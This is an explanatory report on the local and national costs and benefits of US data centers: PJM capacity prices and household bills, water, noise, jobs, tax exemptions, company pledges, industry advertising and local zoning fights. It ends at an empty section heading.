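Utilities fund much of the Electric Power Research Institute's work, and they profit from building infrastructure for data centers. But Rivera Rivota and colleagues report a similar result: between 2019 and 2024, electricity prices generally rose less in states where electricity use grew faster, and in some of those states prices fell after adjusting for inflation. They attribute this mainly to fixed costs. Most grid spending went to refurbishing old equipment, and utilities in states with growing demand could spread that cost over more sales.

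This is only partly reassuring, because developers look for places with cheap power and spare capacity, where prices might have stayed low anyway. That spare capacity will also run out. In Virginia and Texas, the two largest markets for data centers, prices fell after inflation in earlier years but rose in 2025.

State averages can also hide what happens near a data center. In one analysis that the Columbia researchers cite, wholesale prices were up to 20% higher near data centers than in places more than 150 miles away. Nearby households would not pay 20% more, because wholesale power is only part of their bill and utilities usually charge the same rates across a wide area. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* describes a study that found lower-income rural households bore a disproportionate share of the cost.

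The biggest limitation of all four studies is that they rely on past data, which include little or none of the jump in PJM's capacity prices, the most expensive change so far.

### Why bills rose in the PJM region

PJM's capacity price was $28.92 per megawatt-day for the year that began in June 2024. Two years later it was $329.17, according to *Data centers and your electric bills* (Sherman, 2026), an article for the Citizens Utility Board, which represents Illinois consumers. The price for the following year was slightly higher. It would have been close to $530 without a temporary cap that Pennsylvania's governor negotiated, according to Rivera Rivota and colleagues.

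Prices can rise this much because every seller in the auction gets the same price. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 megawatts of capacity sell for $30 each, and demand grows to 105 megawatts and pushes the price to $300. The total cost goes from $3,000 to $31,500. The five new megawatts account for $1,500 of that, and the other $30,000 goes to existing plants. High prices are supposed to encourage companies to build more plants, but customers pay them even if no one builds any.

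The best estimates of how much data centers contribute to this come from Monitoring Analytics, the independent monitor of PJM's markets. It attributes $29.4 billion in capacity charges over four annual auctions, or 46% of the total, to existing and expected data centers, Utility Dive reports. That is about $110 per person in the region of 67 million for each year the auctions cover. Households will not pay all of it directly, because businesses, including data centers, also pay capacity charges.

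In the first seven months of 2026, data centers added $10.48 to the price of a megawatt-hour of wholesale power through the capacity market, or 9% of the total price, according to Utility Dive (2026). That is about one cent per kilowatt-hour. A household using 800 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $8.40 more each month if the cost were spread evenly and its utility passed all of it on.

This is much more than the national studies found, but it doesn't explain most of the recent increase. Wholesale power in PJM cost $116.53 per megawatt-hour in those seven months, $37 more than a year earlier. Even if the entire $10.48 were new since then, it would account for only 28% of the increase.

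The rest came mostly from the price of the electricity itself. Monitoring Analytics (2026) reports that energy costs rose 48% in the first half of the year, while capacity costs tripled from a much lower base. Based on its figures, energy accounted for about three-fifths of the total increase and capacity for about a third. Data centers probably pushed up energy costs too, since meeting higher demand means running plants that cost more to operate, but the monitor's 9% excludes both that effect and transmission. So 9% is a minimum for the full effect of data centers on the wholesale price, and there is no equally good estimate of the maximum.

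In the December 2025 auction, the monitor attributed $6.5 billion in costs to data centers, including $6.2 billion for unbuilt ones that might be running by mid-2027, Utility Dive reports. If developers cancel some of these projects, customers will have paid higher prices because of demand that never arrived.

Forecasts of new data centers accounted for $21.3 billion, or 45%, of the $47.2 billion cost of the capacity that PJM bought in three auctions, according to the monitor. The headline of the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026) wrongly attributes the full $47 billion over three years to such forecasts. The association represents factories, which use a lot of power and have their own reasons to object to the price.

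Electricity supply has not kept up with demand. Developers can build a data center in one or two years, but connecting a new power plant to the grid takes five years on average, and a major transmission line can take ten. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, attributes the slow growth in supply to obstacles outside the market. PJM expects its summer peak demand to grow 17%, from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 by 2030. That growth would cost other customers much less if companies could build power plants as quickly as data centers.

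PJM has already missed its target for reserve capacity in two auctions, by about 210 megawatts for 2026–27 and by about 6,520 megawatts in the next one, according to Utility Dive (2026). A larger shortfall means a higher risk of blackouts.

Sherman warns that blocking a local data center will not protect residents' electricity bills, which may be the most important point for people fighting one. Capacity auctions cover many states, and utilities spread delivery costs over their whole territory. If the developer moves the project to the next county, or to another state in the PJM region, the residents who stopped it will pay about the same for electricity. They will avoid the noise and construction but lose the tax revenue.

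### Can special rates protect households?

A large-load tariff is meant to keep the data center in the second or third row of the invented example. It can require a very large customer to sign a long contract, pay for its own grid connection, and pay for most of the power it reserves even if it uses less. This minimum payment matters most if the AI boom slows down, because a utility may build a plant that lasts 40 or 50 years for a customer whose plans change every few months.

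Oregon now requires utilities to charge data centers a different rate from other industries, and Ohio has moved toward a special tariff after a pause on new data center customers. The tariffs make sense but have several weaknesses, and most are too new for anyone to measure whether they have lowered household bills.

First, it is often hard to tell which costs a data center caused. The cost of a substation that serves only one customer is easy to assign, but when a transmission line a hundred miles away also makes the whole grid more reliable, a utility can call it a benefit to everyone and charge everyone for it. Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite an analysis that found customers in seven PJM states were charged $4.3 billion in 2024 for transmission projects needed to connect data centers. Utilities earn a return on what they build, so they have little reason to build less or to look hard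 for someone else to pay.

Some data centers also buy power under confidential contracts instead of a public tariff. If a utility offers a discount to attract a technology company, other customers may pay the difference. Consumer advocates may be unable to check because they cannot see the terms, so customers have to trust the utility and the commission to judge whether the deal is fair.

Perhaps the biggest weakness of a state tariff is that it does nothing about regional capacity prices. Virginia could make every data center pay for every wire it needs, and the extra demand would still raise the auction price for households in New Jersey. To prevent that, data centers have to add new power plants or agree to use less when the grid is short of power. In January 2026, PJM announced rules for both. Data centers that finance new generation can connect faster, and those that don't may have to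 cut their use or switch to backup generators in an emergency.

Several AI companies have promised to cover the costs they cause. A tariff has the advantage that a commission can enforce it.

### Water

How much water a data center uses depends mainly on how it gets rid of heat. Many centers evaporate water, which is cheap and saves electricity. Others use dry cooling, which relies on air and needs little or no water, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Boom Should Prompt States to Rein in Data Center Tax Losses* notes. (The piece is an opinion column, and suggests requiring dry cooling and similar measures in return for tax breaks.)

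A 100-megawatt data center running at full power and cooled entirely by evaporation would evaporate about 950,000 gallons (3.6 million liters) of water a day, roughly what 3,000 households use. Over a year, that would be enough to put three feet of water on about 350 acres of crops. This is a rough upper estimate, based on the 2.4 million kilowatt-hours of heat the data center would produce each day and the two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour, approximately, that evaporating a liter of water removes.

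Data centers often use much less water than it would take to remove all their heat by evaporation. The Microsoft data center in Iowa that Clark and Halsey described to voters used about 0.4 liters per kilowatt-hour, roughly a quarter of that amount. Data centers in cool places can cool with outside air for much of the year and evaporate water only when it is hot.

A data center's annual water use is a poor guide to the risk of shortages, because demand for cooling water peaks on the hottest days, when lawns and farms also need the most. A town that could easily supply a data center at average demand might struggle in August. The risk is much higher for a small town with one declining aquifer than for a city on a large river. Some sites can use treated wastewater, which takes less from the drinking supply.

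Dry cooling avoids most of this water use, but it generally takes more electricity, especially in hot weather, which adds to the problems with power bills. Some power plants also evaporate water, so dry cooling may move part of the water use to another town. For most communities it is still worthwhile, because a dry region can import electricity more easily than water.

Residents therefore have good reason to ask about water, but they would learn less from the annual total than from which cooling system the developer will use, how much water it will need on the hottest day, and where that water will come from. The answers can make an objection much more or less serious.

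### Noise, exhaust and farmland

A data center's fans and cooling equipment run day and night. The sound from a single compact source drops by about six decibels each time the distance doubles, so equipment that measures 65 decibels at 200 feet would measure about 53 at 800 feet. Sound fades more slowly close to a large campus, where many fans are spread over a wide area. Walls, hills, the type of fan and background noise also affect what people hear. In a quiet rural area, people may notice a steady hum that nobody would hear beside a highway.

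Saving water can also make a data center noisier. Dry cooling has to move more air, which usually means more or larger fans. Where the fans go therefore matters more in a town that requires dry cooling to protect its water supply.

Backup diesel generators are the most common source of local air pollution at data centers. They usually run for a small part of the year, during power failures and regular tests, but there can be many in one place. The Washington Post article quoted by Slashdot links to the paper's earlier report on Virginians breathing exhaust from 10,000 diesel generators. The article also lists noise and damage to neighborhoods and landscapes among residents' complaints.

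Gas plants that power a data center directly may run all year, about 175 times as long as a diesel generator that runs for 50 hours a year. A modern gas plant pollutes less per hour than a diesel generator of the same size, but not by enough to make up for the longer hours. The kind of power a proposed site will use therefore matters a great deal to people who live nearby.

PJM's emergency rules could also make diesel pollution worse. A data center that switches to its generators during a power shortage helps prevent blackouts and saves other customers money, but people nearby breathe more exhaust, often on hot days when the air is already bad.

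The loss of farmland is one of the strongest of these objections locally but the weakest nationally. If all 1,062 data centers in planning in June 2026 took 600 acres of farmland each, which is far more than many will need, they would use about 640,000 acres. That is less than a tenth of 1% of the nearly 900 million acres of farmland in the United States, so losing it would have almost no effect on the food supply.

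But 600 acres is about one-fortieth of a typical Midwestern township, and it is unlikely to become farmland again. A farmer who rents that land to grow corn could lose a large part of his business. The neighbors may care less about the corn than about seeing fields instead of a wall, which a national total doesn't measure.

### Jobs

Data centers provide a lot of work during construction and not much afterward. The construction jobs at one building usually last only a year or two, though a large campus can keep builders busy for longer. If a project employed 1,000 builders for two years and then 40 permanent staff (invented numbers again), the permanent staff would take 50 years to do as much work as the builders did.

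A state may require few permanent jobs in exchange for a tax break. To qualify for Texas's sales tax exemption, a data center of more than 100,000 square feet must create at least 20 jobs and invest $200 million. One larger than 250,000 square feet must create 40 jobs and invest $500 million, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The jobs must pay at least 120% of the area's median salary.

The state has audited 20 of the 138 data centers that qualify for the exemption and found that six had broken its terms, including at least four that had not created the required jobs. Those companies have to pay back the tax they saved. Companies get five years to meet the requirements, so the state has not yet checked most data centers, and the final failure rate could be higher or lower.

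The industry's own figures are much larger. The accounting firm PwC found that data centers directly supported more than 103,000 jobs in Texas in 2024 and added $65.8 billion to the state's economy. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group for companies that build and use data centers, commissioned the study. Texas had 335 operating data centers in 2026, which works out to about 300 jobs each. Many data centers do employ more people than the legal minimum, but the total probably also includes many people who work elsewhere.

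Neither the legal minimum nor the PwC total is a good measure of what a town gains. The legal minimum excludes builders, electricians and local suppliers, while the PwC total doesn't account for what the people it counts would have done otherwise. In a region short of electricians, a data center may mostly take them from other projects, but even 40 well-paid jobs could matter a lot in a town that has just lost its factory.

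### Tax revenue and tax breaks

Tax revenue is a much better argument for data centers than permanent jobs. A data center full of expensive equipment can be worth billions of dollars, and its owner pays property tax on it, while the data center adds few children to the local schools. *Texas data centers to generate $5.1B in local tax revenue* (Cobler, 2026) describes a study which found that data centers will bring in $5.1 billion a year for local governments in Texas by 2028. Economists told Cobler that the money could pay for services or lower other people's property taxes. The study also found that tax breaks would save the companies billions more.

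The most expensive tax breaks are usually sales tax exemptions. In Texas, data centers don't pay the state's 6.25% tax on servers, software, cooling systems or electricity. A company that buys $1 billion of servers saves $62.5 million. Companies replace servers every few years, so they can save that much repeatedly at the same data center.

When Texas created its data center tax exemption in 2013, lawmakers expected it to cost at most $14 million over a two-year budget. The state now projects a cost of more than $3 billion for the 2028–29 budget, according to *Texas lawmakers question whether multibillion-dollar data center tax break still benefits the state* (Gainey, 2026). Good Jobs First, a watchdog group critical of business subsidies, calculates that the cost is approaching $3.3 billion, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). The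 article does not give the period, but it is almost certainly two years, because the state's two-year forecast was $3.2 billion. The state's chief revenue estimator told lawmakers in July that the next forecast would be "significantly higher".

Other states have had similar surprises. The figures below are from a Good Jobs First release that the website AutoInformed reproduced.

| State | Cost of sales tax exemptions for data centers |
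|---|---|
| Georgia | $2.5 billion projected for fiscal year 2026, nearly eight times the earlier estimate |
| Virginia | Nearly $2 billion in fiscal year 2025, including local losses |
| Ohio | $1.6 billion in 2025, up from $555 million in 2024 |
| Texas | $1.3 billion in fiscal year 2026, up from $1 billion in 2025 |
| Indiana | $655 million in total as of 2025 |
| Wisconsin | $1.5 billion during construction of four planned projects, then $269 million a year |

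Local governments also give up property tax revenue. Fortune (2026) cites a Good Jobs First estimate that one Amazon site in Indiana will get $8.2 billion in tax breaks over several decades. The full national cost is unknown because 14 states with exemptions do not publish complete figures for what they lose.

The exemption looks very expensive for the number of jobs that Texas requires. Its forecast two-year cost of $3.2 billion is about $12 million a year for each of the 138 qualifying data centers, or $290,000 a year per job if each one created 40 jobs. This comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because a community gains mainly tax revenue from a data center, not jobs.

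The figures for lost revenue are also flawed because they count the tax on every data center as lost. If a company would have built in another state without the exemption, Texas would never have collected that tax. The actual loss therefore depends heavily on how many data centers would have come anyway. *Testimony to Senate Finance Committee on Data Centers* (2026), by the progressive advocacy group Every Texan, cites a 2025 study in Georgia which found that 70% of projects there did not need the subsidy.

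Suppose ten data centers each get a tax exemption worth $10 million, and seven of them would have come without it. The government loses the $70 million those seven would have paid. It loses nothing on the other three, and it gains whatever other taxes they pay. To make up for the $70 million, each of those three has to pay about $23 million in other taxes, or 2.3 times the value of its exemption. If eight of the ten would have come anyway, the remaining two each have to pay four times the value of their exemption.

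By this test, the Texas exemption might pay for itself. The $5.1 billion in local revenue expected in 2028 is about three times the $1.6 billion a year that the state forecasts the exemption will cost. But the exemption will probably cost more than that by 2028, and some of the local revenue will come from data centers that don't get it. Texas also has a lot of cheap land, so the share of data centers that would have come without the exemption could well be higher than in Georgia. The Data Center Coalition warned lawmakers that repealing the exemption could end the state's rise as a market for data centers. Good Jobs First has argued that in some states the tax breaks cost more than data centers bring in, a claim that other economists and the industry dispute, according to Time.

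Even if a sales tax exemption pays for itself overall, the gains and losses go to different people. The state gives up sales tax, while the counties, cities and school districts around a data center collect the property tax. A homeowner near a large data center has to live with the noise but may get a lower tax bill. Texans 300 miles away are spared the noise, but they have to help make up for the lost sales tax.

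## The case for building, and what companies offer communities

Supporters of data centers argue that the United States needs them to stay ahead of China in AI, and that they enrich the towns that accept them. As opposition has grown, technology companies have promised to pay for their own power, save water and give up some tax breaks. Most of these promises are voluntary, and residents have few ways to enforce them.

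### Competition with China

The national security argument is based on the assumption that AI will be a major source of military and economic power. Better AI requires more computing in data centers. If Americans refuse to live near them, companies will build fewer or go abroad, and China will catch up or pull ahead. In the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), President Trump declared that large data centers must go up "here at home" so that Americans do not come to rely on foreign industries.

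Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, writes in *Covering electricity price increases* that it expects training a single leading model will soon take gigawatts of power. It thinks the American AI industry will need at least 50 gigawatts over the next several years.

The University of Virginia's National Security Institute also describes AI as an arms race, but it puts more emphasis on public support. In October 2026 it argued that AI leadership requires this support as well as land, water and electricity, and that the industry had wrongly assumed otherwise. It says opposition has stalled or blocked more than $100 billion in projects. If the institute is right, concern about China is a strong reason to win residents over.

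The security argument is much stronger for the country than for any one site. When a town turns down a data center, the developer can often build it somewhere else, and China gains little. Fifty gigawatts would take about 100 sites of 500 megawatts each, and companies had more than 1,000 data centers in planning by mid-2026. Many of those are much smaller, but the country could lose a lot of them and still have enough. But every town can reason this way, and if most of them do, developers will have nowhere left to build.

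### What Trump tells communities

Trump wrote on Truth Social on August 31 that the only reason for a community to refuse data centers is that it wants to "end up being backwards and poor" (Herrington, 2026, *Trump Says Communities That Oppose Data Centers Will End Up ‘Backwards’*). He said communities that accepted them would get jobs and "far lower taxes". He added that China "could not be happier" with the movement against data centers (Griffing, 2026, *Trump Pushes Hard For Data Centers*).

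In the same post, Trump wrote that plenty of other places want data centers. If so, a town that refuses one gives up money, but the country loses very little to China. His warning about China makes sense only if refusals become so common that developers run out of willing towns.

Trump had taken a slightly softer line in July, when he told a gathering of governors and executives that they had to "convince" their communities. But he also told them "You can't fight it" and said somebody else would take the money if they didn't, according to *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* (Boak and Daly, 2026).

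Some local Republicans are not persuaded. Dawn Vogel, a Republican supervisor who backed a local moratorium, told reporters that the issue was how best to use land and natural resources, and that data is no use to people without drinking water, according to TechRadar. Labor unions have been friendlier to data centers because they bring construction work.

### The services that data centers run

Supporters also point out that data centers do much more than run AI. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* web page lists 911 call centers, air traffic control, hospital operations, payroll and credit card payments among the services that depend on them.

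This is true, but those services already have data centers, and most of the new demand comes from AI. The IEA's projections imply that AI will account for nearly three-quarters of the worldwide growth in data center electricity use between 2025 and 2030. The argument is stronger against a long ban on all new data centers, because conventional computing is growing too and such a ban would eventually affect hospitals and banks.

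### Economic growth

Companies are spending about $840 billion a year on data centers and the computers and communications equipment inside them, according to Harvard economist Jason Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026). That is about 2.5% of GDP, a larger share than the late-1990s telecom boom reached. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, its fastest in a year, and that investment in computers and related equipment grew at a rate of 37.4%.

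Yet Furman estimates that the buildout has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or roughly $100 billion a year. He used the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to compare the actual economy with one in which data center spending had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, spending exceeded that trend by 1.3% of GDP.

Most of the extra money went abroad. When a company buys a $100 server from another country, the statistics add $100 of investment and subtract $100 of imports, so GDP stays the same. Furman assumes that imports make up 75% of the extra spending, which leaves a quarter of 1.3%, or about 0.3% of GDP, for American producers. The model also accounts for changes in interest rates and other indirect effects, but its result is close to this simple calculation.

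Official figures for the third quarter also show that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). That comparison excludes data center construction, which relies much less on imports.

Furman's estimate is good evidence against the claim that the boom is holding up the whole economy, an idea his earlier work helped to spread. In 2025 he calculated that growth in the first half of that year would have been just 0.1% without data centers and related technology (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). That calculation took out the investment, while the new one also accounts for the imports that came with it and what else the economy might have produced.

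The stock market has mattered about as much as the construction. Adding the rise in AI-related share prices doubles Furman's estimate to 0.6% of GDP and brings the fall in unemployment to 0.3 percentage points. If the buildout ended and those stock gains disappeared, growth in the model would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter point lower the year after. Furman says this would be "nothing resembling a recession", though he does not regard one model as the final word.

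Because the economy was already near full employment, the extra demand from data centers also pushes up interest rates, which makes homes more expensive to build. Housing investment shrank at a 3.3% annual rate in the third quarter.

The estimate is much less useful for judging whether data centers are worth building, because it leaves out any productivity gain from AI, the main economic benefit that supporters expect. Microsoft's *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026) compares data centers to canals, railroads and the electrical grid. Railroads benefited the country mostly through the goods and people they carried, and comparatively little through the wages of the crews who laid the track. If AI turns out to be similar, the 0.3% will be a tiny part of the benefit.

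National figures show little sign of this so far. Furman sees hints of higher productivity from AI but calls them "debatable and not large". Federal Reserve economists also found only small effects in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), based on research they mostly finished in June. The growth argument therefore depends mostly on future gains.

Heavy imports also complicate the security argument. Furman assumes that nearly 90% of the extra spending on computers goes to foreign suppliers. A data center in Ohio gives the United States control over the building and what runs in it, but the country still relies on foreign industries for most of the equipment.

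### A town that got rich

The best local example in the companies' own documents is Quincy, Washington, a small farming town where Microsoft opened its first data center in 2008. Microsoft has since built more than 20 in the area. It reports that Quincy's poverty rate fell from 29.4% in 2013 to 13.1% in 2023, and that the county's annual property tax revenue rose from about $60 million to more than $180 million over two decades. Quincy has a new medical center and a renovated high school.

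Not all of this is because of data centers. Prices rose by roughly two-thirds over those two decades, so the county's revenue slightly less than doubled in real terms. Poverty also fell nationally between 2013 and 2023, though by much less than in Quincy. Even allowing for both, the town seems to have done very well.

Quincy's gains came mainly from taxes and two decades of nearly continuous construction. Microsoft expects more than 650 employees and contractors to work in its Washington data centers by the end of 2027. Even if all of them worked in the 20-odd buildings around Quincy, that would be only about 30 per building. A town that gets one data center, or that gives up most of the property tax to attract it, should not expect the same result.

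### Two pledges and their terms

Microsoft announced its "Community-First" plan in January 2026, writing that it would be "both unfair and politically unrealistic" to ask the public to help pay for AI's electricity when technology companies are so profitable. In March, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. The table compares Microsoft's plan with the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026).

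| | Microsoft's plan | Ratepayer Protection Pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the promise | Microsoft, for data centers it builds, owns and operates | Seven companies at first, later joined by other developers, utilities and governors |
| Electricity | Ask for rates that cover the full cost of serving its data centers | Build, bring or buy new power supply, and pay for it even if they don't use it |
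| Grid upgrades | Pay for those its data centers need | Pay for those their data centers need |
| Water | Use 40% less relative to the size of its operations by 2030, and replenish more than it withdraws | Nothing |
| Taxes | Not ask towns to lower property tax rates | Nothing |
| Jobs | Train local workers | Hire and train local workers |
| Checks | Microsoft publishes water use by region | None |

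Microsoft's 40% target is for water efficiency, so if its data centers doubled in size and it met the target exactly, its total water use would still rise by 20%. Its separate promise to replenish more water than it withdraws, in the same water districts, is stronger. But some of the projects it counts, such as restored wetlands, may do little for a town's supply in a dry summer. Residents also won't be able to tell from published regional figures what their local data center uses.

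Microsoft's plan is fairly generous on property taxes but doesn't mention the sales tax exemptions that cost states so much. The plan is limited to data centers that Microsoft builds, owns and operates, so it seems to leave out any that it rents from other companies.

The Ratepayer Protection Pledge covers many more companies, but it deals only with electricity and jobs, not with noise, farmland or AI itself. It is also unclear whether the promises apply to existing data centers and those under construction or only to new ones, as Latitude Media's *Energy industry greets White House data center deal with a shrug* points out. Companies promise to add extra capacity for the public only "where possible", and governors promise to carry out the principles only "to the greatest extent possible".

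### Who pays while the power plants are unbuilt?

Even a company that keeps its promise to pay for new power plants can raise other people's bills in the years before those plants open.

Anthropic, which was not one of the seven original signers, addressed this gap in February. It promised to pay higher monthly charges to cover all the grid upgrades its data centers need, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to shoulder some costs* (2026). Where new power plants aren't yet running, it will also work with utilities and outside experts to estimate how much its demand raises prices, and cover the increase (Willison, *Covering electricity price increases from our data centers*, 2026).

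This promise could be very expensive. In the invented capacity auction described earlier, the new customer paid $1,500 for its own capacity, but its demand raised the other customers' costs by $27,000. A company that covered both would pay $28,500, 19 times as much as one that covered only its own capacity. Real auctions are rarely that extreme, but experts could easily disagree widely about how much of a price increase one company caused. The promise is worth most to households if someone other than Anthropic makes the final estimate.

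### What critics say, and what companies have delivered

Critics on the right and left doubt that the White House pledge has much force. Travis Fisher of the libertarian Cato Institute thinks it has the right goal but lacks enforcement (Cato Institute, *Data center ratepayer measures lack enforcement, Cato energy expert says*). The left-leaning think tank CEPR calls it a "pinky swear". In Louisiana, where Meta signed the pledge, critics called it a "meaningless piece of paper" (Lowe, 2026, *Critics call Meta's ratepayer protection pledge a 'meaningless piece of paper'*).

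The pledge has no reporting requirement, audit or penalty. AARP, which represents older Americans, suggests that enforceable protections could include upfront payments, financial security in case a project closes, and accounts that separate a data center's costs from households' costs.

The White House answers that the people who set power prices have now signed the pledge too. By July it had the support of 23 governors and at least 187 companies, including 55 utilities. The White House now counts more than 300 organizations as supporters and says they deliver about 80% of the power that American homes and businesses use.

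This helps, because a utility that has signed will find it harder to argue for passing a data center's costs on to households. But utility commissions, not governors, set electricity rates, and in some of the states whose governors signed, including Georgia and Louisiana, voters elect the commissioners. All 23 governors are Republicans, and they don't include the governor of Virginia, one of the two largest data center markets.

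State law may also prevent companies from keeping their promises. R Street Institute's *State utility laws are the primary barrier to Trump’s AI ratepayer protection* argues that companies can't easily bring their own power in states that don't let business customers choose their electricity supplier.

Klaus and MacCarthy (2026) are more hopeful. In *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement*, written for the Brookings Institution, which receives donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, they argue that the pledge makes it politically easier for states to pass binding rules. They found in July that states had enacted only parts of the pledge, and only in some places. Virginia's rule, one of the strictest, dates from November 2025, before the companies signed. They also doubt that solving the electricity bill problem would turn opponents into supporters.

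Most of the evidence that companies keep their promises to communities comes from the companies themselves. In *Building Community-First Infrastructure* (2026), Microsoft says it has contracted for 7.9 gigawatts of new generation in the Midwestern power market, more than double what it uses there. It also says it is spending more than $25 million on water and sewer improvements near its data center in Leesburg, Virginia, and that it helped build a system in Quincy that reuses cooling water and helped pay for a water tower in West Des Moines, Iowa.

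These are real projects, and a town negotiating with Microsoft could reasonably ask for something similar. But several began before the 2026 plan, so they don't show that the plan changed what Microsoft does. Microsoft also concedes in its 2026 sustainability report that solutions are not growing fast enough as AI increases demand for energy, water, land and materials (Microsoft (2026)). No one has yet shown that any of the pledges lowered a household's electricity bill.

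### More money and fewer secrets

By October 2026 companies were offering more. *Amazon's answer to data center backlash* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that Amazon had promised $1 billion for community college, job training and home energy upgrades. Although that is a large sum for colleges, it would not buy much support. Non-supporters in the University of Virginia survey named a median price of $10,000, and at that price $1 billion would pay for 100,000 people.

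Amazon also promised cleaner backup diesel generators and more information about energy and water use, according to *Facing pushback on data centers, tech giants are promising hosts more money* (Levy and Huamani, 2026). Like Microsoft and Google, it says it has stopped requiring local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements. Because of those agreements, residents sometimes first heard of a project when it appeared on a town board's agenda, and developers often used a code name to hide the technology company's identity.

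Companies would give up little by ending the secrecy, and this may be the easiest of their promises to verify, since local officials can say whether anyone asked them to sign a secrecy agreement. It will not satisfy everyone. Sam Burleigh, who helped start a citizens' group in Montour County, Pennsylvania, dismissed the companies' commitments as "propaganda" (Huamani (2026), in *'It's impossible to build without them'*).

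### Advertising and campaign money

The industry and its investors are also spending heavily on persuasion. The largest known fund belongs to Build American AI, a nonprofit with about $50 million on hand, according to *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (Curi, 2026). In August the group announced a campaign of advertising, research and local organizing, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. It does not have to name its donors, but *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (Moore, 2026) links it to the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna.

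Its message has moved somewhat closer to the critics' position. One of its earlier social media posts read, "Data centers are not evil" (Ecarma (2026), in *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers*). The August campaign presents Texas as a model, partly because Governor Greg Abbott wants data centers to pay for their own infrastructure, although he had also paused new grid approvals.

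Build American AI is allied with Leading the Future, a super PAC, meaning it can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. By early September, Leading the Future had spent more than $28 million through its affiliates on House and Senate races. It chooses candidates for their views on regulating AI, so not all of that spending is about data centers. Build American AI is starting a second super PAC, Building the Future, to support candidates for state and federal office.

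The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, runs a separate campaign through chapters in eight states, with names such as Virginia Connects and Texas Connects. Moore reports that ads from five of the chapters have nearly 54 million views on YouTube. Viewers can't tell from the names that the industry is behind the chapters.

Campaigns and outside groups spent $173 million on ads about data centers in the 2026 general election, and almost all of the ads portrayed the centers negatively, according to *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026). Democrats spent $140 million of that and Republicans $28 million. In Ohio, Democrats spent nearly $28 million and Republicans nothing.

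AdImpact, the firm that tracked the spending, found no commercial that made an overtly positive case for data centers. The industry's own ads make that case, so AdImpact probably was not counting them as election ads. Even if Build American AI had spent its entire $50 million before the election, critics would have outspent it by more than three to one. Candidates who wanted the industry's support apparently avoided mentioning data centers to voters.

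## How a local fight over a data center runs

Opponents of a data center have the most power while it still needs a vote from the local council. But they often don't hear about it until the developer has lined up the land and talked to officials. Even a landslide vote in a later referendum can fail to stop the project that residents most oppose. In November 2026, voters in Wilmington, Ohio, overturned the rezoning of about 546 acres, but the deal behind it had reportedly collapsed months before. An Amazon data center planned nearby, which never went to a vote, is still moving ahead.

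### Before the public hears about it

A developer first looks for a site with enough land and power. It often pays the landowner for an option, the right to buy the land at an agreed price within a set time. If the town says no, the developer loses only what it paid for the option, so it can afford to try several towns at once. In Valparaiso, Indiana, a developer agreed to give up its option on farmland before filing any official plans. Residents had raised concerns about water, power, noise and property values, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Indiana's city of Valparaiso pulls the plug on Agincourt data center project*.

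Secrecy helps a developer at this stage, because a landowner who knew the buyer was Amazon would ask for more money. But people near Amazon's site in Wilmington say that city leaders knew about the project for nearly a year before the public did (Christian, 2026, *'We don’t want to live here anymore'*). Jessica Sharp, who lives about 200 feet from the site, moved in a few months before the announcement and heard about the project from a neighbor. It seemed to her like "a done deal from the day that the public found out" (WYSO, 2026, *Federal judge*).

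Closed meetings can also lead to lawsuits. In Scioto County, Ohio, a resident has sued the county commissioners, alleging they broke the state's open meetings law while setting up a special incentive area for a Google data center (Scioto County Daily News' *Commissioners Respond to Open Meetings Lawsuit Over Data Center*).

### The request, the hearings and the vote

The next step depends on how the town has zoned the land. Farmland usually needs a rezoning, and the council is making law when it votes on one, so it has wide freedom to refuse. On industrial land, the developer may need only approval of its site plan, which shows the buildings, roads and drainage. Officials are supposed to check that plan against existing rules, and a developer can more easily challenge a refusal in court.

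This gives developers a good reason to look for industrial land. Aligned Data Centers chose a site in Pataskala, Ohio, partly because the zoning specifically allowed data centers. The city's planning staff said the company had answered every question put to it in three hearings, but the council rejected the site plan, according to The Reporting Project's *Pataskala residents cheer city council vote to reject site plan*. The village of South Bloomfield, Ohio, eliminated all its industrial zoning to avoid applications from data centers, WYSU (2026) reports. The zoning change will presumably keep out factories too.

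A rezoning requires public hearings. Ohio towns generally have to publish a notice 30 days before the hearing and mail one to adjoining property owners at least 20 days before. A planning commission reviews the request first. In some places it only advises the council, but in others it can reject a project itself. The commission in Fayetteville, Georgia, rejected a 300,000-square-foot data center in January 2026. The developers appealed to the city council, then dropped the appeal the day before the council was due to hear it (FOX 5 Atlanta, *Fayetteville data center project halted as developers withdraw appeal*, 2026).

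Some people who complain at a hearing want more information or better terms rather than the project's cancellation. Wilmington resident Lacey Cluley argued that Amazon "can afford to build to our standards, not the other way around", although she questioned whether the data center had to be built at all, according to WYSU (2026). A council can attach conditions to its approval, and it often votes separately on tax breaks, which gives residents another chance to bargain.

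### What opponents can do

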